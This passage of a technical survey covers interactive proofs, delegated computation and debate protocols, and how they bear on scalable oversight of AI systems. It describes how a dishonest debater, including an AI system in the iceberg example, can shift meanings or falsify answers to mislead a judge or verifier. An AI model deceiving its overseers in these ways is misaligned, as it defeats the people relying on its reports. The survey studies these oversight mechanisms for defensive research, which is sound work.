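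The original theorem guarantees only that the prover runs in polynomial time. In 2012, Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler built the first implementation and reduced the prover's work to about S·log S, or roughly 500 million steps for the example. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) extends GKR to computations with rounded numbers and gives a near-linear algorithm for the prover's messages. Rounding requires a new error analysis at every step, because the original checks rely on exact equality.

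Eight hundred rounds are inconvenient over a slow network. Kalai and Ran Raz compressed such a proof into one question and one answer using *private information retrieval*, which lets a user fetch a database entry without revealing which one. The verifier picks all its random numbers at the start and sends them as hidden requests. For each round, the prover prepares a table of its replies to every possible challenge and applies the hidden request to it. The tables have polynomial size because each GKR reply depends on only the last O(log S) random bits. The result is an argument system, since a prover with enough computing power could uncover the requests and tailor its answers to them.

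### Regular wiring and shallow circuits

The verifier needs the values of add and mult at one random point per layer. Finding them by reading the whole circuit would take as long as evaluating it, so the circuit needs a short description. Suppose each gate multiplies two neighbours in the layer below, so that gate z takes its inputs from the gates labelled z followed by 0 and z followed by 1. Then mult is a product of simple factors. For each bit of z, one factor checks that the three labels agree in that bit, and two more factors check that the input labels end in 0 and 1. The verifier can evaluate this product with about a hundred multiplications for a layer of a million gates.

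Goldwasser and colleagues allow much less regular circuits, requiring only that a program with O(log S) bits of memory can print the circuit. For these circuits, the prover supplies the wiring values and proves them correct with a second run of the protocol. The second run needs no further proof of its own wiring, because computing the wiring values takes little memory, and circuits built from low-memory programs have wiring simple enough for the verifier to evaluate alone.

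For a circuit with no short description, the verifier can do the slow part of its work before it knows the input. It tosses its coins, computes the wiring values it will need for them, and keeps only the coins and those values. It can use them for just one proof, because the prover learns the coins during the conversation and could use them to cheat the next time.

Deep circuits are a harder problem. If a program hashes a number a billion times in a row, each hash depends on the one before, and nobody knows a much shallower circuit for the whole chain. The verifier would have to go through at least a billion layers, so it might as well compute the hashes itself.

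### Long computations with little memory

Some long computations have shallow circuits because they use little memory. If a machine's complete state fits into s bits, a circuit can tabulate which of its 2ˢ states lead to which in one step, then in two steps, four steps and so on. It doubles the number of steps by checking every possible midpoint state in parallel. Covering t steps takes log t doublings, each about s layers deep.

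GKR then gives a verifier that runs in time n times a power of s and a prover that runs in time polynomial in t·2ˢ. If s is proportional to log n and t is polynomial in n, the prover runs in polynomial time, whereas provers in earlier protocols needed more than polynomial time even for these computations. But the circuit needs up to 2³ˢ gates per layer, which is about a billion for 10-bit states and 10¹⁸ for 20-bit states. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether the prover could run in time polynomial in t alone and use memory polynomial in s, with a verifier as fast as before.

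Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2016), in *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation*, gave interactive proofs for polynomial-time computations whose memory may be as large as n raised to a small constant power, far more than log n. The honest prover still runs in polynomial time, the verifier runs in almost linear time, and the number of rounds is constant.

Their approach divides the computation into k stretches. The prover sends the machine's state at each boundary, which takes little communication if the states are short, and the verifier has to check that every stretch leads from one state to the next. A *batch proof* lets the verifier check all k stretches with much less than k times the work of checking one.

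*Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes how a batch proof turns one false claim into many. The parties run k proofs side by side with the same random challenges, and in each round the prover sends only a short checksum of its k replies. Each proof must be *unambiguous*, meaning that only one reply in each round leaves the prover a real chance of being accepted later. The checksum identifies a single list of replies among those that differ from the correct list in only a few places, so a prover with one false claim must give wrong replies in many of the k proofs. If at least d proofs are wrong, a random sample whose size is k/d times a power of log k almost certainly contains one of them, and the verifier can drop the rest. The parties repeat this until the batch is small enough to check directly.

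The proofs in a batch must also use public coins. Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion from secret to public coins is of little use here because it can make an efficient honest prover inefficient.

In the batch proof of Reingold and colleagues, the communication grows at least in proportion to k. Berger and colleagues reduce this growth to a power of log k, which allows doubly efficient proofs for longer computations. For computations that use polynomial memory, the earlier method handled running times up to n to the power (log n)^δ, for a constant δ much smaller than 1/2, and the new one handles n to the power O(√(log n / log log n)). This exponent grows without limit, but very slowly. Ignoring the constant factor, it is about 2 for n = 2²⁰ and 10 for n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Such computations can run for exponential time, and for most of that range nobody knows a doubly efficient proof. These methods also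 need a full description of the computation, so they don't carry over directly to programs that consult an oracle, as Chen and colleagues point out.

### How little memory a verifier needs

The GKR verifier can discard each layer once it has a single claim about the next. In the binary version, it still has to store a point with 20 coordinates of 61 bits each. The original protocol writes the labels with fewer symbols from a larger alphabet, which reduces the verifier's memory to O(log S) bits. That is enough to keep track of a few positions in the input, but not to store the conversation.

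With so little memory, it matters whether the prover sees the coins:

| Verifier's memory | Coins | Time limit | Problems it can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(log n) bits | public | polynomial | exactly P |
| O(log n) bits | private | polynomial | exactly PSPACE |
| constant | public | none | some problems in P, more than without a prover |
| constant | private | none | at least all problems solvable in time 2^O(n) |

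With public coins, the prover knows what is in the verifier's memory, so its best reply depends only on the verifier's current state. There are polynomially many states, so the calculation that puts IP inside PSPACE takes polynomial time here, and the verifier can't check anything outside P. Conversely, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund had shown that a verifier with log² n / log log n bits of memory is enough for all of P. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that logarithmic memory is enough, using the fact that every problem in P has a polynomial-size circuit that a low-memory program can print. The circuit can be deep, since the verifier may take polynomial time and only its memory is limited.

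Private coins raise the limit to PSPACE, a result that goes back to Anne Condon's work on verifiers with little memory. The small verifier runs a protocol such as Shamir's and has the prover write out, step by step, everything a verifier with more memory would have computed. It must check that each snapshot of that larger memory follows from the one before, although it can't store either. To do this, it treats a snapshot's bits as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates the polynomial modulo a prime p at a random number r as the bits arrive. Two different strings of L bits give the same value with probability below L/p, so a prime with O(log n) digits is enough. The verifier has to keep r secret, because a prover who knew it could construct false snapshots with matching values.

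By contrast, Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem shows that secret coins give no extra power to verifiers with polynomial memory. The number of steps the verifier can take in sequence also matters little. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that verifiers with constant parallel running time can still check all of PSPACE.

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Larry Stockmeyer studied verifiers with constant memory. Such a verifier has a fixed number of internal states, however long the input is, and can only toss coins and move back and forth over the input. Dwork and Stockmeyer proved that with private coins and no time limit, it can check every problem solvable in time 2^O(n). Some of these problems are provably outside P, whereas a verifier with public coins can check only problems in P, even if it has logarithmic memory. This proves, without relying on any conjecture, that private coins make constant-memory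 verifiers more powerful.

A machine with constant memory can use probabilities in place of a counter. In 1981, Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to test, without a prover, whether a row of zeros followed by a row of ones has equally many of each. The machine reads the input repeatedly, tossing a coin for every symbol, and waits for a pass in which all the tosses for one row come up heads. This happens equally often for both rows if they have the same length, and more often for the shorter row if they don't. The machine first compares the lengths modulo a small number, so that any remaining difference is large enough to detect reliably. With 100 symbols in each row, it has to wait about 10³⁰ passes.

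A coin-tossing machine with constant memory, polynomial expected running time and no prover can recognise only the *regular* languages, the patterns that a finite automaton recognises without coins. Condon, Hellerstein, Pottle and Wigderson later proved that a prover doesn't help if the machine's coins are public and it reads the input only once, from left to right.

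## Two opposed provers before a polynomial-time judge

In the protocols so far, the verifier has to catch a lying prover itself, usually by asking random questions. In a *debate*, a second prover has that job. One debater argues that a claim is true, the other argues that it is false, and a polynomial-time verifier, called the judge, reads their messages and picks a winner without needing randomness. Both debaters have unlimited computing power, and each sees everything the other writes.

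### Playing out a formula

Quantified formulas like those in Shamir's proof describe debates of this kind. Alice claims that the formula is true and chooses the values of the "there is" variables. Bob claims that it is false and chooses the values of the "for all" variables. They choose in the order in which the variables appear, and the judge then checks whether the chosen values satisfy the formula. Take this one, where ¬ means "not":

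∃x₁∀x₂∃x₃ ((x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃))

The first clause requires x₁ or x₂ to be 1, and the other two require x₂ and x₃ to differ. Alice wins by setting x₁ to 1, waiting for Bob's x₂ and giving x₃ the opposite value. If she opened with x₁ = 0, Bob would win with x₂ = 0. She would also lose if she had to choose x₃ before Bob chose x₂, because Bob could copy her value.

A quantified formula is true exactly when Alice can win whatever Bob does. Every PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a quantified formula of polynomial length, so a debate between perfect players decides it. The judge evaluates the formula only at zeros and ones, so this argument relativises, unlike the proof of IP = PSPACE.

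Debates can't decide anything outside PSPACE, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can work out who wins. For the example, it has eight endings to go through:

| x₁ | x₂ | Formula if x₃ = 0 | Formula if x₃ = 1 | Result of Alice's best x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Bob chooses x₂ to minimize the last column, which gives 0 if x₁ = 0 and 1 if x₁ = 1. Alice therefore chooses x₁ = 1 and wins. This is the same depth-first search that shows IP is contained in PSPACE, except that it takes a minimum at Bob's turns instead of an average over the verifier's coin tosses.

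### From alternating machines to AI systems

Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, credits this result to Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer, who published it in 1981 as a theorem about *alternating* machines. A machine for an NP problem accepts if at least one of its possible guesses leads to acceptance. An alternating machine can also make a second kind of guess, where every possible choice must lead to acceptance. The two kinds of guess correspond to Alice's and Bob's moves, respectively.

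Debates with k turns, for fixed k, decide the problems at the kth level of the polynomial hierarchy, and debates with polynomially many turns decide all of PSPACE. Christos Papadimitriou showed that debates still decide exactly PSPACE even if Bob plays at random and Alice only has to win with probability at least 1/2. An interactive proof with public coins is also a debate against a random Bob, but with a gap between Alice's winning probabilities for true and false claims.

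*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned the theorem into a proposal for training AI systems. Two systems debate a question, a human decides which gave the most true and useful information, and each system learns to win. In the theoretical version, a polynomial-time algorithm replaces the human.

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes:

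| Range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 + 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 15 |

The judge checks the additions, tests whether 15 is prime and declares Bob the winner. For numbers of up to 1,000 bits, the debate takes 1,000 rounds, and the judge runs only one primality test. The best counting algorithm that Irving and his co-authors cite takes about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps. Unlike the protocol for the permanent, this one doesn't have to merge the smaller claims, because Bob knows which one is false.

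The same halving settles disputes about long computations. Alice gives the state of a machine at the end and at the midpoint, Bob says which half is wrong, and after 100 rounds they have narrowed the dispute from 2¹⁰⁰ steps to one. This works if a state is short enough to write down and the computation is deterministic.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies only, since they don't expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They also ran a small experiment in which two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that acted as judge. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The experiment shows that the training can work on a simple task with a fixed judge, but it provides little evidence about arguments in ordinary language.

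### Private questions to each debater

The judge can do more if it can question each debater in private. *Short Quantum Games* calls this a *refereed game*. The judge may toss coins, and it decides what each debater learns about the other's answers.

Secrecy changes how the debaters should play. Suppose each debater sends one bit, and Alice wins if the bits match. If Bob sees Alice's bit first, he always wins. If neither sees the other's bit, each does best by tossing a coin, and each wins half the time. A depth-first search would give the wrong result, a certain win for Bob, because it would let him choose the best reply to a bit he can't see. Players in refereed games therefore need *mixed strategies*, which choose moves at random with suitable probabilities.

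Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor set up a general framework for games of this kind. In 1997, Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian determined which problems the judge can decide by asking private questions when the winning probabilities for true and false claims must differ by a fixed gap. The judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE if it asks each debater one question and gets one answer back, and exactly those in EXP if it has polynomially many rounds. EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, lies between PSPACE and NEXP.

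Refereed games stay inside EXP even though writing down a mixed strategy, which assigns probabilities to whole plans for the game, could take doubly exponential space. A player who remembers everything it has seen needs only one number for each sequence of its own moves. There are exponentially many sequences, so an algorithm can find the best strategies by solving an exponentially large system of linear inequalities. The power of refereed games with a fixed number of turns, three or more, was still an open question according to *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010).

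### A judge who reads a constant number of bits

If the debaters again see everything, the judge can read far less. Having Alice follow an ordinary debate with a probabilistically checkable proof that she won would not be enough, because changing one bit of a transcript can change the winner. Alice could lose the debate, write a correct proof about a transcript that differs from the real one in a single bit, and pass nearly every spot check.

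Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, avoid this by making the debaters repeat themselves. For a formula with n variables, the debate has g rounds, where g is much larger than n:

1. In each round, a debater writes down a tree containing every line of play the opponent has validly put to it so far, together with its own reply to each.
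2. If both are honest, the tree is a single line of play that grows by one variable per round. Once all n variables have values, the debaters repeat the finished line until the end.
3. The judge reads the last two trees, which share exactly one line of play. If this line gives every variable a value, the judge evaluates the formula there and is done.
4. If the line is unfinished, someone has been stalling. The judge picks one of Alice's earlier rounds at random and reads it together with Bob's round just before it. A debater whose tree breaks the rules, or doesn't fit inside that debater's final tree, loses.
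5. If both trees pass, the judge looks at the longest line they share. Alice wins if it ends with a move by Bob, because she has then replied to him, and loses otherwise.

If the formula is false and Bob is honest, a stalling Alice can pass this test only in rounds where she has lengthened the line that the final trees share. She can do that at most n − 1 times without completing the line. The judge picks from (g − 3)/2 rounds, so it wrongly declares her the winner with probability at most 2(n − 1)/(g − 3). For 100 variables and 19,803 rounds, this bound is 1%. If the formula is true and Alice is honest, she always wins.

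The judge now reads at most four rounds, but each is long. To let the judge read only a constant number of bits, the debaters encode their trees so that any change to a tree alters many places in its encoding. Alice then ends the debate with a probabilistically checkable proof for each possible outcome of the judge's coins. Each proof shows either that the judge would have accepted the four trees or that Bob failed to encode one of his properly. The judge tosses O(log n) coins and reads O(1) bits of the debate. Condon and colleagues prove that such judges can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

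Like the PCP theorem, this result implies that even approximate answers can be hard to find. Suppose Alice and Bob play a formula game in which she tries to satisfy as many clauses as possible. For some constant ε, deciding whether she can satisfy all of them or fewer than a fraction 1 − ε is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker estimates that all this repetition at least cubes the debate's length, even with newer encodings. His own version converts an ordinary debate that a circuit of s gates can judge into a checkable debate whose length is s times a power of log s. Its judge flips log₂ s coins, plus a number proportional to log log s. A judge who needed only 90% of log₂ s coins would lead to a much faster algorithm for quantified formulas than any known, so there is little room for improvement.

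To avoid this length, Drucker uses a code for two-way conversations that works even if an adversary alters almost an eighth of the bits. When a claim is false, Bob can force a transcript that differs in a constant fraction of places from every transcript that would make Alice the winner. A debate with this property is called *stable*, and spot checks of Alice's final proof are enough to catch her. The debaters could ignore the code, so they also hold a side debate, with a constant number of turns, about whether the transcript follows it.

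### Counting every bit the judge reads

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask the same question about a judge who uses no randomness, because human attention is scarce when supervising AI systems. They define *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits that the judge must read from the input and the transcript. This measure doesn't count the length of the debate.

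Suppose a circuit with s gates computes the answer, and Alice claims the answer is 0. She writes down the value of every gate. Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs, or points out that the output gate has value 1. The judge reads the gate's name, which takes log s bits, and then its value and the values of its two inputs. The total is log s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit with about a million gates.

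This method also works on the judge. Any polynomial-time judge is equivalent to a circuit of polynomial size m, so after an ordinary debate Alice can write out the judge's whole calculation and Bob can dispute one gate. The new judge reads log m + 3 bits, which is O(log n). Every problem in PSPACE therefore has a debate in which the judge reads only O(log n) bits.

Conversely, a judge who reads a·log n bits can look at fewer than nᵃ places across all possible answers. The judge's instructions therefore fit into a table of polynomial size, and the debaters can skip any round whose bits the judge never reads. The table may differ for each input length and may be hard to compute, so the exact class is PSPACE/poly. This class contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory and a polynomial-length *advice* string, which depends only on the input's length.

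Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove an upper bound of O(log n) on the number of queries the judge needs for an n-bit input. They conclude that a million-bit input requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. But 20 is log n itself, the minimum for any problem whose answer depends on every input bit, and the proven bound is larger by a constant factor. It is about 43 queries if the judge of the original debate needs a circuit with n² gates, and about 63 with n³ gates.

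Proving that some problem needs noticeably more than log n bits would be very hard. If a problem in P needed at least log n + 6 bits, the bound of log s + 3 would imply that every circuit for it has at least 8n gates. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the best known lower bound for such a problem is about 5n, so proving even this small increase would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

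The 1995 judge reads a constant number of bits and the 2026 judge logarithmically many, yet they decide essentially the same problems. The two models count different things:

| | Condon and colleagues | Brown-Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | O(log n), not counted | none |
| Reading the input | not counted | counted |
| Places read | depend on the input and the coins | may depend on bits already read |
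| Bits counted | O(1) | O(log n) |
| Problems decided | PSPACE | PSPACE/poly |

The 1995 debate also works without the judge's O(log n) coin flips if Bob chooses their outcome in a last move. An honest Alice passes every possible check when the claim is true, so the choice doesn't help Bob, but when the claim is false, at least one check fails and he can choose it. The judge must then read Bob's choice, which takes O(log n) bits. Condon and colleagues note that without coins, a judge who reads only a constant number of bits can decide only problems in P.

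Counting the judge's reads of the input as queries also introduces a logarithm, and letting the judge toss coins can't remove this one. Suppose two inputs differ only in bit i and have opposite answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct a single transcript that is consistent with honest play on both, so the judge can't tell them apart without reading bit i. The judge must be able to find any of n such bits, which takes at least log n − 3 queries even if it tosses coins and may err with probability 1/3.

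### Questioning copies of a debater

An ordinary debate can't handle claims about objects that are too large to describe in the transcript. If each state of a machine has exponentially many bits, Alice can only describe the midpoint state vaguely. She can then change her interpretation of that description to fit whichever half of the computation Bob disputes.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (*Writeup*) ran into the same problem in 2019 when people debated physics puzzles at OpenAI. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, its displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning was being challenged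 less, and the honest debater had too little space to explain the switch.

Their remedy is *cross-examination*, in which a debater can question copies of the opponent from earlier points in the debate. The copies don't see what anyone has said since, or each other's answers. In the iceberg debate, Bob can ask an early copy of Alice what she means by "the iceberg" and attack whichever step fails under that meaning. If Alice changes the meaning later, he can quote the copy's answer. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same term for a different procedure, in which Bob disputes one gate of a written calculation.) Since people can't be copied, Barnes and colleagues suggest teams of two, in which a partner who has heard only the earlier part of the debate answers the same question.

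In theory, cross-examination raises the reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Take a formula that is so large that only a small circuit generating it fits on the page, and suppose Alice claims that it is satisfiable:

1. Bob names one of the exponentially many clauses.
2. The judge asks three copies of Alice for the values of the clause's three variables. Each copy sees only the claim and the name of one variable.
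3. Alice wins if the three values satisfy the clause.

If the claim is true, all the copies answer from the same satisfying assignment, and Bob can't find a clause that fails. If it is false, the copies' answers still form a single assignment, because each answer depends only on the variable asked about, and Bob names a clause that this assignment violates. Alice herself, seeing all three questions, could invent values that satisfy the clause.

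Random answers don't help Alice much. If each variable takes the value that copies of Alice choose more often, the resulting assignment violates some clause. When the judge asks about that clause, all three copies give these more common values with probability at least 1/8. If the judge repeats the question 100 times with fresh copies, the chance that the clause holds every time is at most (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or less than two in a million.

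Two separated provers can also establish any claim in NEXP, but they need an algebraic encoding because nobody tells the verifier where the error is. Making a prover forget earlier questions has the same effect as copying it. Feigenbaum describes games in which the player defending the claim has this limitation, and these games decide exactly the problems in NEXP. For debate with cross-examination, NEXP is only a lower bound. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* compares this kind of debate with other proposed ways of training AI systems and leaves open whether any of these methods can go beyond NEXP.

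### The assumption of perfect play

The judge in a debate, unlike the verifier in an interactive proof, rejects a false claim only if the opponent finds the winning replies. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* makes this explicit by defining a training method as one that "accesses" a class of problems if the judge can follow a strategy under which an optimal system always answers correctly. The judge must know that the system is optimal, but needn't be able to verify its answers. If the judge accepts only what it can verify without assuming optimality, debate accesses nothing beyond NP.

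One commenter on the post objected that nobody can build machines that solve problems outside P, so an argument about optimal play in PSPACE games doesn't establish that any real system is safe. Another replied that results about the optimum are still useful, just as engineers have more confidence in a learning algorithm if it provably converges given unlimited resources. This is a reason to study such games, but it doesn't bound the error when play is suboptimal. Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as an empirical question for each setting.

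The theorem can require an honest debater to do a vast amount of computation. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains so that he can dispute the half containing Alice's error in every round. For 1,000-bit numbers, counting them takes about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps by the best method Irving and his co-authors cite. If he guessed instead, and Alice always kept her error in one half, he would end up at the false claim with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, identify the same limitation in the original proposal, whose honest debater must be able to simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps.

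## When single steps can be judged only by a black box

A verifier can finish the sum-check protocol alone because the last step is arithmetic, but many claims end in a step that isn't arithmetic. Chen and colleagues give the example of a language model that drafts a long legal contract. Whether a passage is correct depends on human judgement, which nobody can write down as a formula, so the verifier has to ask someone. In other cases, the verifier has to look something up in a database or run an experiment.

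Theorists describe such a task as a circuit with *oracle gates*. Besides the ordinary gates that compute AND, OR or NOT, the circuit has gates that send a query to the black box, called the oracle, and output its answer. The prover and the verifier can both query the oracle, but the verifier should make far fewer queries than the whole computation requires, because each one may take up a person's time.

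### Where sum-check breaks

At the end of the sum-check example, the verifier had to compute g(5, 7, 9). If g contained an oracle gate, the verifier would have to ask the oracle a question with a 5 in place of its first bit. If the oracle were a lawyer who judges contracts, the lawyer couldn't answer, because a computer stores every contract as zeros and ones.

The parties could try to define the missing values. Say the oracle answers two-bit questions, and its answers to 00, 01, 10 and 11 are a, b, c and d. Exactly one polynomial with no powers above 1 takes these values, and at the point (5, 7) it equals 24a − 28b − 30c + 35d. The verifier needs all four answers to compute this, because each one affects the result. If the questions have 100 bits, it needs 2¹⁰⁰ answers. The prover could send the value instead, but the verifier could not check it. The GKR protocol fails for the same reason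 at any layer with oracle gates.

### A claim that one prover can't prove

A cleverer protocol wouldn't solve this problem in general. Suppose the oracle holds a table of random bits with 2ᵐ rows and m columns, and tells anyone who asks which bit is in row w and column i. The prover claims that no row consists only of zeros. Each row is all zeros with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so for large m the claim is true for about 37% of tables and false for the rest. An algorithm with polynomial memory can settle it by reading one row after another. A single prover, however powerful, can't convince a polynomial-time verifier:

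1. Take a table for which the claim is true, and suppose that an honest prover convinces the verifier.
2. Overwrite a random row with zeros, which makes the claim false.
3. A cheating prover now sends whatever the honest prover would have sent for the old table.
4. The verifier can notice the change only by asking about the overwritten row. If m = 100 and it asks a million questions, it does so with probability below 10⁻²⁴.

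The verifier therefore accepts the false claim almost as often as the true one. In 1994, Chang and colleagues proved that if the oracle is random, IP is smaller than PSPACE with probability 1. In a debate, by contrast, Bob names the all-zero row and the judge reads its m bits.

Complexity theorists first used oracles to show the limits of proof techniques. In 1975, Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed one oracle relative to which P equals NP and another relative to which they differ, so no proof technique that relativises can settle the question. Fortnow reports in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that, of the hundreds of results that followed over nearly two decades, only some about interactive proofs failed to relativise.

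Other true theorems can fail with an oracle because the machine has awkward access to it. For example, a Turing machine can run faster by packing several symbols into one, but it can't pack its oracle queries this way. Fortnow argues that interactive proofs fail for the deeper reason that they rely on algebra. IP = PSPACE becomes true again relative to oracles with a suitable algebraic extension, which also answer at points such as 5 and 77. With a general oracle, the PCP theorem fails badly too. Fortnow constructs an oracle relative to which, for any fixed k, some claims in NP have no proof that a verifier can check by reading nᵏ bits, even if it tosses polynomially many coins.

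Fortnow also warns against inferring anything from results about random oracles. IP = PSPACE is true, for example, but fails relative to almost every oracle. When the black box stands for a person, however, it is part of the task, and the verifier can't do without it. The separation then applies to any protocol that uses nothing about the person except their answers. It doesn't rule out protocols that exploit some regularity in those answers, since people don't answer at random.

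### The relativisation heuristic

According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The team offers this only as a heuristic and doesn't define exactly what counts as a non-relativising result. Someone may find a useful protocol that breaks the rule. That would be welcome, because techniques that don't relativise are often stronger.

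The rule also applies only when people, or something equally opaque, do the checking. If an ordinary program can check the answers, algebraic methods still work. For example, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train models to prove to such a program that their answers are correct.

Relativising isn't sufficient either, because an oracle that all parties share can represent human judgement and its limits, but not the limits of an AI system's own intuition. Modelling those limits requires a second oracle.

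If every step may consult an oracle, known protocols replace provers who cooperate, or a prover who works alone, with provers who compete:

| Problems to decide | Without an oracle | With any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | one prover | two competing provers |
| NEXP | two separated provers, who may conspire beforehand | two competing provers, whose copies anyone can question |
| RE | two separated provers who share entangled particles | two competing provers who can point to places in a table of unlimited size |

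For RE, the debaters commit to the table and exchange pointers to its cells. A debater can move a pointer by one row or column, and the others can verify the move. A pointer may need more bits than the judge can read, and no real computer has unlimited memory, so this protocol is only of theoretical interest.

Using competing provers also requires stronger assumptions. Chen and colleagues note that debate between AI systems assumes that both systems have the right incentives, that they are equally capable, and that one of them is truthful. They therefore ask how much a single prover can do with an oracle if, as in delegated computation, the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does much less work.

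### Why the verifier must ask nearly everything

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, studied computations of t steps that can query a random oracle (ROM stands for random-oracle model). They proved that for some of these computations, no sound protocol can limit the verifier's queries to a vanishing fraction of t. This holds even if the verifier can run longer than the computation and the prover can send very long messages.

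Suppose a computation asks a million questions and outputs the AND of the answers. The prover claims all the answers are yes, but one is no. A verifier who asks m of the questions at random finds the false answer with probability m in a million, so a verifier who asks 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of finding it.

The prover can't send evidence that makes up for the questions the verifier doesn't ask, as a variation on the example shows. With random answers, the AND of a million bits is practically never 1, so let the output be the parity instead, which is 1 if the number of yes answers is odd. Suppose the parity is 0 and a cheating prover claims it is 1. The prover picks one of the million questions at random, pretends that its answer is the opposite, and runs the honest prover's program on the altered oracle. Unless the verifier asks that question, it sees exactly what it would see if the claim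 were true. A verifier that accepts true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3 must therefore ask at least a third of a million questions.

This way of cheating takes little more computation than an honest proof, so the result also applies to argument systems. A hash tree lets a verifier check a long computation by reading very little of it when there is no oracle, but cryptography doesn't similarly reduce the number of questions when there is a random oracle.

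Barbara and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the length of the prover's messages for claims with a witness, which is the string an NP-style proof would write down. For example, the witness for the claim that the table of random bits *does* contain an all-zero row is the row's label, which is m bits long. A message of s bits can take only 2ˢ forms, and for each one the verifier can read only polynomially many rows. With m = 100, s = 50 and a million questions per message, the verifier could reach fewer than one row in a billion across all possible messages, so the prover can't do much better than send the label.

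The theorem also matters to cryptographers who build chains of proofs, in which each proof shows that the previous one is valid. The verifier of a hash-based argument calls the hash function, so if the hash is modeled as a random oracle, "the previous proof is valid" is a claim about a computation that queries the oracle. Barbara and colleagues rule out such chains when each step's computation may query the random oracle. They leave open whether chains about ordinary computations, which don't query the oracle, can exist in the random-oracle model.

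Their proof relies on two oracles that differ in very few answers but lead to opposite outputs. Such a pair can't exist if changing a few answers never changes the output. It also can't exist if every possible oracle is a low-degree polynomial over a large field, because two different polynomials of this kind disagree almost everywhere. Chen and colleagues construct single-prover protocols for both cases.

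### Computations that survive wrong answers

Chen and colleagues call a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. To change the output, a cheating prover must falsify more than that fraction, so the verifier can catch it by checking a random sample of answers. At ε = 1%, each check has a greater than 1% chance of finding a false answer, so the probability that 460 checks find none is below 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or about 1%. The verifier needs the same 460 checks whether the computation makes ten thousand oracle queries or a billion.

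The verifier also has to know that the prover hasn't changed its answers after seeing the sample. The simplest of their protocols uses a hash tree:

1. The prover runs the computation, lists every question it asked the oracle together with the reply, and sends the root of a hash tree over the list.
2. Using Kilian's protocol, the prover shows that the list leads to the claimed output, and that each question on it is the one the computation would ask at that point. This claim involves no oracle, because the replies are now just data.
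3. The verifier opens random entries of the list, puts their questions to the oracle and compares the replies.

Chen and colleagues use 2/ε samples (200 when ε = 1%), which all miss with probability at most 1/e², or about 13.5%. They state a soundness error of 1/2 for the protocol, and repeating the protocol reduces this error.

An honest prover must reproduce the oracle's answers exactly, because the verifier rejects after a single mismatch. An AI system that predicts a person's answers correctly 99.9% of the time would have about a 37% chance of failing at least one of 460 checks. A practical version would have to tolerate a few mismatches and take more samples to compensate.

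Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a result that depends on a few of their answers doesn't mean much. But their contract example isn't robust, since a single bad passage makes the contract incorrect. They suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Redundancy of this kind doesn't help much with the contract. Suppose it has 1,000 passages, exactly one is bad, and 101 people judge each passage. Even if all the judges agree, a cheating prover needs to falsify only 51 of the 101,000 answers, or 0.05%. The verifier needs about 9,100 checks for a 99% chance of finding one of them, whereas asking one person about each passage takes only 1,000 questions. With more judges per passage, the prover would still need to falsify only about one answer in 2,000.

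An overall majority vote fares better, but its result is sure to stay the same when 1% of the answers are wrong only if the winning side leads by more than two percentage points. The definition requires robustness for every input, so a vote that might end in a near tie doesn't qualify.

Researchers don't yet know which realistic oversight tasks are robust, and Chen and colleagues call for experiments to find out. Their verifier also needs a description of the whole computation, even though it lacks the resources to run it. If nobody knows how to break a task into steps, these protocols don't apply.

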